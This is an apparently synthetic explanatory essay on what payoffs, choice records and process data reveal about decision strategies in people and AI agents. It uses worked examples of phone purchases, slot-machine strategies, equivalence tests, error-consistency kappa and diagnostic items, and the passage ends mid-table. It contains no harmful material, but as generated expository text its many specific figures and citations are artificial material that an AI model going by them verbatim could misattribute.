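# Inferring decision processes from task payoffs in AI agents and humans

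## Scores, choices and decision processes

Psychologists have long tried to infer how people decide from what they do. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs that make choices in a task. Many of them run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and often train further to follow instructions. If a person and an AI agent play the same game, or work through the same problems, and finish with the same number of points, an observer can conclude little from the points alone about how each of them decided. The observer learns only that each has some way of earning that many points on that task. How much more the observer can conclude depends on what else the two have in common, as an everyday purchase can illustrate.

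Ruth and Karl each need a phone, and the shop stocks three. Ruth rates every phone from 0 to 10 on price (the cheaper the phone, the higher the rating), battery and camera, and adds up the ratings. Karl reads the price tags and takes the cheapest phone.

| Phone | Price | Price rating | Battery | Camera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €300 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 22 |
| B | €400 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
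| C | €500 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 20 |

Both buy phone A. A payoff, or score, is the total reward that a task gives an agent. If Ruth's total is a fair measure of how good the purchase is, each of them has a payoff of 22. Their choice records are also the same. A choice record is the sequence of choices an agent made, with what the agent saw and received at each step. Here it has a single entry, in which the agent saw three phones on the shelf and bought phone A.

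Ruth and Karl differ in strategy, the rule that fixes which information to use and which option to choose given that information. Van den Bos, Bruckner and colleagues (2017), in *Computational neuroscience across the lifespan*, call a strategy like Ruth's compensatory, because a strong point on one feature can make up for a weak point on another. Karl's is non-compensatory, because even a better camera can't make up for a higher price. The same strategy can be carried out by different decision processes, the steps by which an agent gets from information to a choice. Karl might walk along the shelf and remember the lowest price so far, or sort the shop's web page by price and take the first item. The mechanism is whatever parts of a brain or a model carry out the process.

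Similarity between two agents therefore has three grades, from weakest to strongest: the same payoff, the same choices and the same process. Phones B and C both total 20, so a customer who buys B and a customer who buys C get the same payoff from different choices. Ruth and Karl make the same choices. Karl shares a process with any customer who reads the tags along the shelf as he does. Agreement in payoff or in overall choice rates is an outcome match, whereas agreement in how two agents reach their choices is a process match. Choice rates belong with the outcome because they leave out most of the information about individual choices. Two people who each buy the cheapest coffee on six of ten shopping trips have the same rate, but they may have chosen differently on as many as eight trips.

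Chance can disrupt this ordering. Two gamblers who follow the same rule can leave the casino with different sums, and two agents whose shared process includes a random step will not always make the same choices. Different scores therefore don't prove that the processes differ.

### Marr's three levels

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) uses a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information. The top level covers what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions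 together define addition. The middle level covers how the device represents the numbers and the algorithm it uses to sum the prices. A register usually adds the rightmost digits first and carries. The bottom level covers the physical parts, such as wires and transistors.

A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as a cash register, even though their parts are entirely different. Different parts are therefore not evidence of different procedures, which matters when comparing a brain with a computer. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* gives the example of an artificial heart, which does the work of a human heart but is made of other materials. A correct sum also doesn't reveal which algorithm produced it because, as Marr notes, several algorithms can often do the same job even when the representation stays fixed.

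Ruth and Karl plainly differ at the middle level, but it is harder to say whether they differ at the top. Ruth wants the best phone overall. Karl may want the cheapest phone, which is a different problem, or he may also want the best one and have found price a good enough guide. His purchase is consistent with both explanations, so a shared payoff may not show even which problem each agent was solving.

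A person can also switch procedures while the problem stays the same. In *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs*, Weis and Kunde (2024) asked 108 people to judge whether two shapes on a screen were the same or mirror images, after rotating one of them either mentally or with the arrow keys. The mental method had been substantially less accurate in pilot data, so Weis and Kunde made the keys fail on about 15% of trials to narrow the gap. Participants did worse after switching methods than after repeating one, as measured by response time divided by accuracy. Counting the correct answers for each method would not have shown this difference. Response time is a form of process data, which is evidence beyond the choice itself. Other examples are the information an agent looks up, its spoken or written reasoning, and its internal activity.

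Marr's division is open to dispute. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had earlier used four levels, with the choice of particular mechanisms placed between the algorithm and the hardware. *Marr's three levels*, a later re-evaluation in the journal *Minds and Machines*, objects that the word "level" conflates two kinds of shift in explanation, one of grain and one of function in context. Peebles and Cooper (2015), in *Thirty years after Marr's vision*, observe that attention has shifted away from the middle, algorithmic level, as neuroscientists explain behaviour from the brain upwards and Bayesian modellers explain it purely from the problem downwards. The middle level is the relevant one for comparing decision processes, wherever exactly its boundaries lie.

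### Weak and strong equivalence

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Zenon Pylyshyn draws a related distinction between theories of the mind. A theory is weakly equivalent to a subject if it accounts only for the subject's input-output behaviour in the laboratory, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces the behaviour. These terms can also be applied to AI agents. An agent is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same procedure.

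Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, states the stronger notion exactly. Procedures P and Q are strongly equivalent if and only if they are weakly equivalent and, in any system able to run both, every intermediate state *s* of P has exactly one counterpart *f*(*s*) in Q, with matching steps: whenever P goes from *s* to *t*, Q goes from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*t*). He borrows an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer answers the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126. One rule that fits is

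(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

and another has + (2*n* − *n*) at the end in place of + *n*. The two rules agree on every number, but a machine that runs the longer one doubles and subtracts where the other machine does neither. They are weakly equivalent without being strongly equivalent.

An observer who had stopped testing at 5 would have accepted a much simpler rule, "repeat the input", and would have expected 6 where the computer gives 126. Further testing can distinguish rules that agree only on the inputs tried so far, but no test of outputs can distinguish rules that agree on every input.

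The second case can also arise in everyday choices. Suppose a shopper knows only whether each phone passes or fails on five features, and gives the features the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 in order of importance. Each weight exceeds the sum of all those after it, which is how van den Bos and colleagues define a non-compensatory strategy. The most important feature on which two phones differ therefore decides between them. A shopper who adds up the weights of the features each phone passes will always buy the same phone as one who goes down the list and stops at the first difference.

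Flanagan thought that requiring an explanation to tell such rules apart was too strict, and was inclined to accept any rule that fits the evidence. Buller replies that the rules describe incompatible processes between input and output. Buller seems plainly right if the question is how the machine decides, since at most one of those descriptions can be true of a given run. Flanagan's tolerance does no harm when people care only about the outputs.

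Response times can provide evidence about the states in between. In a 1966 experiment that Pylyshyn and Buller both discuss, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. A person could stop searching the memorised list on finding the item or always search to the end, and the answers would be the same but the response times would differ. With four items on the list, a search that stops on finding the item needs 2.5 comparisons on average when the item is there and four when it is not, so each extra item should slow "no" answers twice as much as "yes" answers. Sternberg found that each extra item slowed both equally, which suggests that people always search to the end, although Pylyshyn adds that disagreements persist.

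Timing of this kind presupposes a definition of a single step. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, holds that every algorithm presumes some set of basic operations, so there is no neutral way to describe a cognitive process. He also denies that there are necessary and sufficient conditions for an operation to count as basic. Evidence of an intermediate state shows that an operation breaks down further, but a lack of such evidence does not show that it is basic. Karl's "find the lowest price" is one step in a coarse description and a series of digit comparisons in a finer one. Two agents may match on the coarse description but differ on the finer one, so a claim that their processes match has to specify the level of detail. Buller goes further and argues that response times can be evidence for one algorithm over another only if types of computational state correspond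 to types of brain state. On his view, we cannot determine which procedure people use without also studying the brain.

### Where the grade of similarity matters

How much of this matters to an observer depends on the purpose of the comparison. It matters most obviously for prediction under new conditions. Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits electrical blips, with a double blip regularly before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Anyone could write a program that reproduces the regularity and still learn almost nothing about the box. If the box sends German words instead, the pattern disappears and the program's predictions fail.

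Marr similarly observes that, in real vision, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance or when they lack critical information. Evidence from human perception persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but they kept their account of the problem itself. In the phone shop, the new condition might be a fourth model. Phone D costs €250 and rates 10 for price, 3 for battery and 4 for camera, for a total of 17. Karl would buy it, and Ruth would stay with phone A. We could predict this difference from their strategies, but not from their identical purchases the week before.

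Researchers who use an AI model in place of human subjects, perhaps to test a price change before paying participants, face the same difficulty because they usually want to know how choices shift when something changes. A standard formula in the review by van den Bos and colleagues gives the probability of taking a gamble over a safe option as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θd*)), where *d* is how much more the gamble is worth to the agent than the safe option, and *θ* is how sensitive the agent is to such differences. Suppose a person has *θ* = 1 and an AI model has *θ* = 0.25. When the two options are worth the same, both agents gamble half of the time, so their outcomes match perfectly. When the gamble is worth 2 more, the person takes it 88% of the time and the model 62%. A researcher who relied on the model would report a shift of 12 percentage points, but the person's shift is 38.

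Van den Bos and colleagues use hypothetical adolescents and adults to describe a related error. A group that differs only in being less sensitive to differences in value can appear risk-seeking with one set of gambles and risk-averse with another. An AI stand-in for people can be useful without sharing the whole human decision process, but it must respond as people do to the particular change under study. Matching human averages before the change is poor evidence that it will.

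For trust, knowing an agent's decision process matters more than whether that process resembles a human one. Suppose Ruth hands her shopping to an AI agent that has so far bought whatever she would have bought. If the agent decides as Karl does, it will buy her phone D the week it comes out, and any seller who discovers the rule can sell her a bad phone by cutting its price. Ruth needs grounds for thinking that the agent's procedure takes account of what she cares about, including in cases that nobody has tried. The agent doesn't have to decide the way she does. Computers do arithmetic in a completely different way from the one people learn at school, as Pylyshyn points out, and people have good reason to rely on them for it.

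The payoff is enough when only results under the tested conditions matter. A firm choosing between two programs for ordering phones from a fixed catalogue can run both many times and keep the one with the higher average score, provided that the score includes everything the firm cares about. The tested conditions include the options on offer, the information displayed and the scoring method, so they no longer hold once phone D is added to the catalogue.

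## How far a matching payoff narrows down the strategy

A game with two slot machines shows how far a shared payoff narrows down a player's strategy. On each trial the player picks one machine. The better machine pays 1 point with probability 0.8 and the worse one pays 1 point with probability 0.2; otherwise the player gets nothing. Some players stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss, a strategy psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift. Others know which machine is better but pick it on only 80% of trials, chosen at random. This is a case of probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it pays.

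Matching and win-stay, lose-shift both average 0.68 points per trial. A matcher chooses the better machine on 80% of trials and wins 80% of the time there. It chooses the worse machine on the other 20% and wins 20% of the time there, so its average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A win-stay, lose-shift player at the better machine stays there if it wins, which has probability 0.8. At the worse machine, it switches if it loses, which has probability 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Either way, its next choice is the better machine with probability 0.8, so it has the same average payoff as the matcher.

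From the second trial on, both strategies pick the better machine with probability 0.8, whatever the previous choice was. An observer who sees only the choices, and not the wins and losses, therefore cannot tell the two players apart, however long the list of choices is. Strategies that predict the same data in this way are called observationally equivalent.

The full choice record, which includes what the player received, does separate them. The table gives the expected counts for 100 trials.

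| Machine and result | Trials | Repeats by win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, win | 64 | 64 | 51.2 |
| Better, loss | 16 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Worse, win | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Worse, loss | 16 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 68 |

Both players repeat their choice 68 times, but the win-stay, lose-shift player repeats after every win and never after a loss, while the matcher repeats after 52 of 68 wins (76%) and 16 of 32 losses (50%). An observer can calculate such rates from a real record by dividing the number of repeats after a win, or switches after a loss, by the number of opportunities for each, as in *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*. A short record is often enough to tell the two players apart, because a matcher does what win-stay, lose-shift requires on 68% of trials and so has about a 1% chance of doing it twelve times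 in a row.

Real players make mistakes, so the version of win-stay, lose-shift in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* includes a slip rate *ε*, the probability that the player does the opposite of what the rule requires. Such a player repeats their choice after a share 1 − *ε* of wins and a share *ε* of losses, which add up to 100%. In *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour*, about 850 people did a different task and repeated their choice on average after 54% of wins and 56% of losses. Those figures add up to 110%. A mixture of win-stay, lose-shift players should not produce that total, whatever their slip rates, so at least some participants were probably doing something else.

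Even a perfect record of 100% and 0% would not show which decision process a player uses. The player may follow the rule directly, without estimating what the machines are worth. But a learning model in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, which estimates values, produces the same behaviour when it uses only the latest outcome, searches for no patterns and never explores.

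### What a payoff can rule out

In the slot-machine game, the long-run average payoff is 0.2 + 0.6*q*, where *q* is the share of trials on which the player picks the better machine. An average of 0.75 requires a *q* of about 92%. A matcher has a *q* of 80% by definition, and so averages 0.68. Win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.68 − 0.36*ε*, where *ε* is the probability of a slip, so its average is at most 0.68. A player who reliably averages 0.75 is therefore using neither strategy.

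It takes many trials to establish that an average is reliable. Over 100 trials, the matcher's total has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The figure is higher for win-stay, lose-shift, at 5.8, because that player's wins tend to come in runs. A total of 75 would be unremarkable for either. Over 1,000 trials, a total of 750 is almost five standard deviations above the expected total for matching and almost four above that for win-stay, lose-shift.

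Many other strategies also fit a payoff of 0.75. A player who chooses at random but picks the better machine on 92% of trials earns 0.75. A player who changes machines only after two losses in a row earns 0.749, because they stay at the better machine for 30 trials on average and at the worse one for about 2.8, which puts 91% of their choices on the better machine. Only an average payoff of 0.8 shows which machine the player chose, because a player can't sustain it without picking the better machine on practically every trial. Even then, the payoff doesn't show whether the player worked out the odds or just likes the machine on the left.

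Learners who differ greatly can also earn similar amounts. Van den Bos and colleagues simulated two learners that estimated the value of each of two options and, after each outcome, moved an estimate part of the way towards that outcome. The learning rate, which is the fraction moved, was 0.6 for one learner and 0.05 for the other. After a first win worth 1 point, an estimate that started at 0 would rise to 0.6 in the fast learner and 0.05 in the slow one. Over 500 simulated runs of 30 trials, their average performance was similar. The researchers were thinking of age groups such as children and older adults, who might score equally badly because one group overreacts to recent outcomes and the other hardly reacts to them.

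### The information bound

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a general limit on what a payoff can reveal. Let *S* be the strategy, *R* the choice record and *P* a payoff that someone computes from *R*. Then

*I*(*S*; *P*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *R*),

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Adding up the points can lose information about the strategy but can't create any. Anyone who has the record can compute the total and draw every conclusion that the total allows.

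Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a matcher or a win-stay, lose-shift player, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The long-run average payoff removes none of this uncertainty. The total payoff from one run of 100 trials removes less than 0.02 bits, and only because the totals of win-stay, lose-shift players vary more. A full record of 13 trials removes at least 0.96 bits.

The bound applies only if the payoff depends on nothing outside the record. If a game adds a bonus for finishing quickly, the final score may contain information about the decision process that a list of choices and winnings does not. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that the record is enough to identify the decision process. In a repeated game with a partner who always cooperates, for example, an agent that always cooperates makes the same choices and earns the same payoff as one that retaliates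 only when provoked.

Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, describes a similar limit in economics. Economists derive from a theory the conditions that hold when everyone is choosing as well as they can given what others do, then check whether people's behaviour meets those conditions. If it does, they still can't deduce the theory from the behaviour. Smith warns against believing that a theory must be true because the observations agree with it.

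### Flat maxima

In the slot-machine game, each additional percentage point of choices that go to the worse machine lowers the payoff by 0.006 points per trial, so a player can get close to the maximum only by choosing the better machine almost every time. Many other tasks have a flat maximum, where a player can stray far from the best strategy and lose very little.

Decision weights are a common example. Suppose a shopper cares equally about battery and camera, and that the two ratings vary independently across phones, each following a bell curve. A shopper who mistakenly gives the battery twice the weight of the camera still gets 95% of the improvement that equal weights would bring over a random pick. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.5, that shopper gets 98%, and one who ignores the camera gets 87%. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists found that weights of +1 and −1 often predict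 as accurately as the optimal weights from a multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining several predictors.

Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, calculate the loss from a suboptimal strategy when a person judges which of two lights is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. The best strategy is to answer "the first" whenever the probability that the first is brighter exceeds 1/2. If all probabilities come up equally often, a person who uses threshold *p* earns an average of 1/2 + *p* − *p*² cents per trial, which is 0.75 cents at the best threshold and 0.6875 at 1/4 or 3/4, a loss of about 8%. The loss is small because a misplaced threshold changes the answer only when the probability falls between that threshold and 1/2, and the closer the probability is to 1/2, the less the change lowers expected earnings. Even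 someone who picks a new threshold at random on every trial loses no more than 12%.

The same calculation shows how a payoff can conceal something a researcher wants to measure. In a task where people listen for a tone in noise, someone whose threshold varies from trial to trial may appear 30% less sensitive to the tone than they are. According to Winterfeldt and Edwards, this variation costs the listener less than 10% of their earnings, so they have little incentive to hold the threshold steady. Multiplying all the payoffs increases the amount of money lost but leaves the percentage the same.

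Flat maxima also make it harder to interpret choices that look wrong, as a dispute over first-price auctions illustrates. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose four bidders each value the object at between $0 and $10, with all amounts equally likely. If all four care only about their expected earnings, theory predicts that each will bid three quarters of their own value. A bidder with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, for an expected profit of 15.6 cents. Bidding $4.25 instead gives an expected profit of 13.6 cents, so overbidding by 50 cents reduces the expected profit by about 2 cents.

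In experiments, people bid more than this theory predicts. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers had measured how far bids were from the prediction, when it would be more natural to measure how much expected payoff the bidders lost. He concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in a comment also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, replied that Harrison had reported only median losses. A median bid has little chance of winning, so a mistake in it costs little, and the median hides larger losses elsewhere. They also pointed out that expected-utility theory has no natural unit for judging whether a loss of utility is small. In one series of their experiments, participants would have earned $48.42 on average by bidding as the theory predicts, but they earned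 $22.48. Most tellingly, they reported that people still bid too high in experiments that multiplied the payoffs by 3 and later by as much as 20.

The reply is convincing about overbidding, since carelessness about small losses should diminish as the losses grow. Harrison's objection still applies wherever nobody has raised the stakes. A deviation that barely reduced the player's payoff may reflect indifference, so it is weak evidence of a different strategy.

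### Non-significant differences and equivalence tests

Researchers often claim that two agents perform equally well because a statistical test found no significant difference between their scores. *A Hematologist-Level Deep Learning Algorithm (BMSNet)* compared a program that identifies cells in bone marrow smears with six visiting staff members, using a sample of ten. The program's results had a mean correlation of 0.960 with a laboratory reference method, and the staff's ranged from 0.952 to 0.990. The paper found no significant difference and concluded that the program had reached the staff's level.

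They may be right, but the test doesn't establish it. A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero, and with a small sample, even a large true difference can easily produce such data. Suppose two players each have 100 trials at the slot machines and win 70 and 66 points. The difference in their averages is 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.17. The scores are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a difference larger than the gap between 0.68 and the best possible average of 0.8.

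An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the players differ. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and tests whether the data can reject differences that large in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the data do so if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 0.03, the players with 70 and 66 points fail, so their comparison is undecided. If they instead played 5,000 trials each and averaged 0.684 and 0.679, the interval would run from about −0.010 to 0.020 and they would pass. These intervals treat trials as independent. If one player uses win-stay, lose-shift, the runs of wins widen the second interval slightly, so that it runs from −0.012 to 0.022.

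The result depends on the margin, which needs separate justification. With a margin of 0.03, a win-stay, lose-shift player who slips on 8% of trials would count as equal to one who never slips. The test also compares only payoffs, so given enough trials, a matcher and a flawless win-stay, lose-shift player would pass with any margin, because their true average payoffs are identical.

### Unequal payoffs from the same strategy

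Players with the same strategy can earn different payoffs, even in the long run. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift flawlessly might earn 0.68 per trial, while three others who use the same strategy each earn 0.644. One does the opposite of what the rule requires on 10% of trials. Another forgets the last result on 20% of trials and picks a machine at random. The third has a faulty display that reports 10% of wins as losses and 10% of losses as wins. All three pick the better machine on 74% of trials. An observer who knows only the true results cannot tell which of these faults a player has.

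Researchers can separate the choice of a strategy from its execution by running the task twice, as van den Bos and colleagues recommend for comparing age groups. In one condition people choose their own strategy, and in the other the experimenter tells them which to use. If a gap between the groups remains when everyone uses the same strategy, at least part of it comes from execution.

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to AI. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They appear to expect objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone argues that researchers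 should make similar allowances for machines by giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each.

Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People wouldn't describe it that way, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels from the same list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the answer format.

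Similar problems arise with LLMs. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, LLMs did as well as people or better.

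The amount of computation an experimenter allows a model also affects its score. Huginn-0125, an experimental language model, refines its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a test item about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars" because something was too big. After a few steps the model favours "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more steps it correctly favours "glow sticks".

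*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. A tired person, however, may make more mistakes. Researchers can also score other agents against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". A fair comparison needs scores from actual people under the same conditions.

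Researchers could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure if they never tested the excuse. Firestone's example of a proper test is Nim, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees might be unable to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but no grammar, which makes a real difference in linguistic ability between chimpanzees and humans more plausible.

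Firestone sees a similar case in machine vision, where nine neural networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a trivial task for people. Neither the sharpness of human sight nor the list of answers could explain the gap. The researchers who ran the test blamed the networks' design, in which signals only travel forwards. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later found in a case study of visual reasoning that feedback might not be necessary, contrary to earlier suggestions. The nine networks' failure therefore does not show that every network of that design must fail.

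## Telling strategies apart by the choices on which they disagree

Two agents with the same score may get different items wrong, so the simplest way to learn more than the score shows is to compare their errors. Suppose a person and an AI model answer the same 200 questions and each gets 180 right. If their errors are independent, we should expect both to be right on 162 questions and both to be wrong on 2. Counting both cases as agreement, they agree on 164 questions, or 82%. Suppose instead that they agree on 182 questions, or 91%. Each is then wrong alone on 9 questions, and both are wrong on 11, compared with the 2 expected if their errors were independent.

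In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measure this surplus with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. They call the result error consistency. If *A* is the observed agreement and the agents have accuracies *p* and *q*, then

*κ* = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *E* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

is the agreement to expect from chance alone. In the example, *E* is 0.82 and *κ* is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means that the agents err on exactly the same items, and a kappa of 0 means that they agree only as often as chance predicts. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa has a simple reading when the two agents are equally accurate. A kappa of 0.5 is what we would see if one agent copied the other's result on half of the questions and answered the rest independently.

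Geirhos and colleagues hold that consistent errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, since weakly equivalent procedures make the same errors. Whether consistent errors are necessary depends on how much chance the strategy involves. Two players who match probabilities at the slot machines share a strategy, but each picks the worse machine on a random 20% of trials, so their expected kappa is zero.

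An observer can estimate how much chance affects an agent's choices by comparing repeated runs of the same task. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared three runs from each of six vision-language models on a task of following paths in a picture. Agreement between runs of the same model, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. On that task, a person who had a kappa of 0.75 with GPT-5.4 would agree with it about as well as its own runs agree with each other.

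### Errors of people and AI models

Geirhos and colleagues asked ten people and a set of image classifiers to name the object in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had presented as the best current model of the primate visual system, had an average kappa of 0.066 with people and a kappa of 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these classifiers very likely use different strategies.

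*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low human–machine kappa to differences in accuracy. Unequal accuracies do limit kappa. An agent that is 90% accurate and one that is 60% accurate can agree on at most 70% of items, which happens when the worse agent makes every error the better one makes, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.29. An agent that makes no errors has a kappa of zero with any agent that makes some. A low kappa is therefore good evidence of different strategies only if the accuracies are similar.

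Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 trials, a 95% confidence interval can span 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential later comparison of 52 vision models. When they reanalysed that comparison, people still agreed more with each other than the models agreed with people, but the confidence intervals of models with neighbouring ranks overlapped. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models could have been the second most consistent with people. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per agent and an accuracy of around 75%. For more recent vision models, *LAION-C* (2025) gives human–model kappas between 0.15 and 0.45.

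Language models show a different pattern. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 LLMs short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so the correct completion is that the soup gets colder. People and models often got this wrong, although both did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71% correct. The model that best fitted their answers, gemma-4-12b, averaged 61%, and its preference for the correct answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy across problem types. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but resembled people less. This may be partly because accurate models make few errors that could match people's.

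Kappa also ignores which wrong answer an agent gives, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If one agent calls a cat a dog and another calls it a car, kappa counts them as agreeing. The specific wrong answer can be informative, though. When two runs of the same model both failed on a path-following picture, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, even though there were very many possible answers.

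More than one rule may produce exactly the same wrong answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers had an LLM edit a few lines of a correct program, and kept the edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly. This worked for about half of the human errors and half of the AI errors. For the typical human error that they could reproduce, they found two different programs that produced it.

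One of these programs selects the rightmost object in the grid, whereas the correct rule selects the least common one. The two rules give the same output on the puzzle's first two examples but differ on the third, so only the third can show which rule a solver has adopted.

### Building diagnostic items

A decision problem on which candidate strategies predict different choices is a diagnostic item. A researcher who knows the candidates can work out in advance which problems will be diagnostic. Suppose the phone shop now labels each phone only as passing or failing on price, battery and camera, in that order of importance, and a customer chooses between phones X and Y. The customer might use one of three strategies:

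- **Take-the-best:** go down the list and let the first feature on which the phones differ decide.
- **Tallying:** count the features that each phone passes, choose the phone with more, and guess if the counts are level.
- **Weighted adding:** give each feature a weight, add up the weights of the features that each phone passes, and choose the higher total.

Two phones can differ on three features in 13 ways, not counting cases that only swap the phones' names. In nine of the 13, all three strategies pick the same phone. The table shows the other four, with two sets of weights for weighted adding.

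| Price favours | Battery favours | Camera favours | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weights 4, 3, 2 | Weights 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Y | X | Y | Y | X |
| X | Y | tie | X | guess | X | X |
| X | tie | Y | X | guess | X | X |
| tie | X | Y | X | guess | X | X |

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 are non-compensatory, so they always lead to the same choice as take-the-best, and no item can distinguish the two. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 lead to a different choice from take-the-best only in the first row, where battery and camera together outweigh price by 5 to 4. They differ from tallying only in the rows where tallying produces a tie, because the weighted totals there are still unequal.

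With three features, a researcher who leaves out ties can't detect weighted adding, because on the remaining items the customer chooses exactly like someone using another strategy. If the largest weight exceeds the sum of the other two, the choices match take-the-best, and if it is smaller than their sum, they match tallying. The researcher needs to repeat the tied items too, since a tallier who guesses will pick X half of the time but has only about a 3% chance of picking it five times in a row.

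Platzer and Bröder (2012) used a design of this kind in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*. In their study, 67 students memorised four items of clothing worn by each of ten murder suspects. The students then learned how many witnesses agreed on each item of the murderer's clothing, which ranked the items by importance, and judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Among the 45 possible pairs of suspects, take-the-best and tallying choose opposite suspects in 8, and tallying produces a tie in another 17. In the remaining 20 pairs, both strategies choose the same suspect, so the students' choices can't distinguish them.

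### Classifying a choice record

People make mistakes, so their choices rarely fit a strategy perfectly. Platzer and Bröder therefore found the strategy that made each student's choices most probable, allowing for an error rate. The same method works for a phone customer. Suppose she makes 20 choices of the kind in the first row of the table and 20 of the kinds in the other rows. She picks Y in 17 of the first-row choices and X in 18 of the others.

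The first step is to count how many choices match each strategy's predictions. Take-the-best predicts X throughout, which matches 3 of the first 20 choices and 18 of the rest, for a total of 21. The strategy with weights of 4, 3 and 2 predicts Y on the first 20 and X on the rest, which matches 17 + 18 = 35. Tallying also matches 17 of the first 20, but it predicts a coin flip on the rest.

The next step assumes that the customer departs from her strategy with a constant probability *ε*. If a strategy makes *n* definite predictions, of which *m* match, and leaves *g* choices to guessing, the likelihood of her record is

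*L* = (1 − *ε*)^*m* × *ε*^(*n* − *m*) × (1/2)^*g*.

*L* is largest when *ε* equals the share of definite predictions that fail, provided that share is no more than half. The last column of the table divides *L* by the likelihood of the same record if she had guessed all 40 times.

| Strategy | Matches | Error rate | Likelihood relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 21 of 40 | 0.475 | 1.05 |
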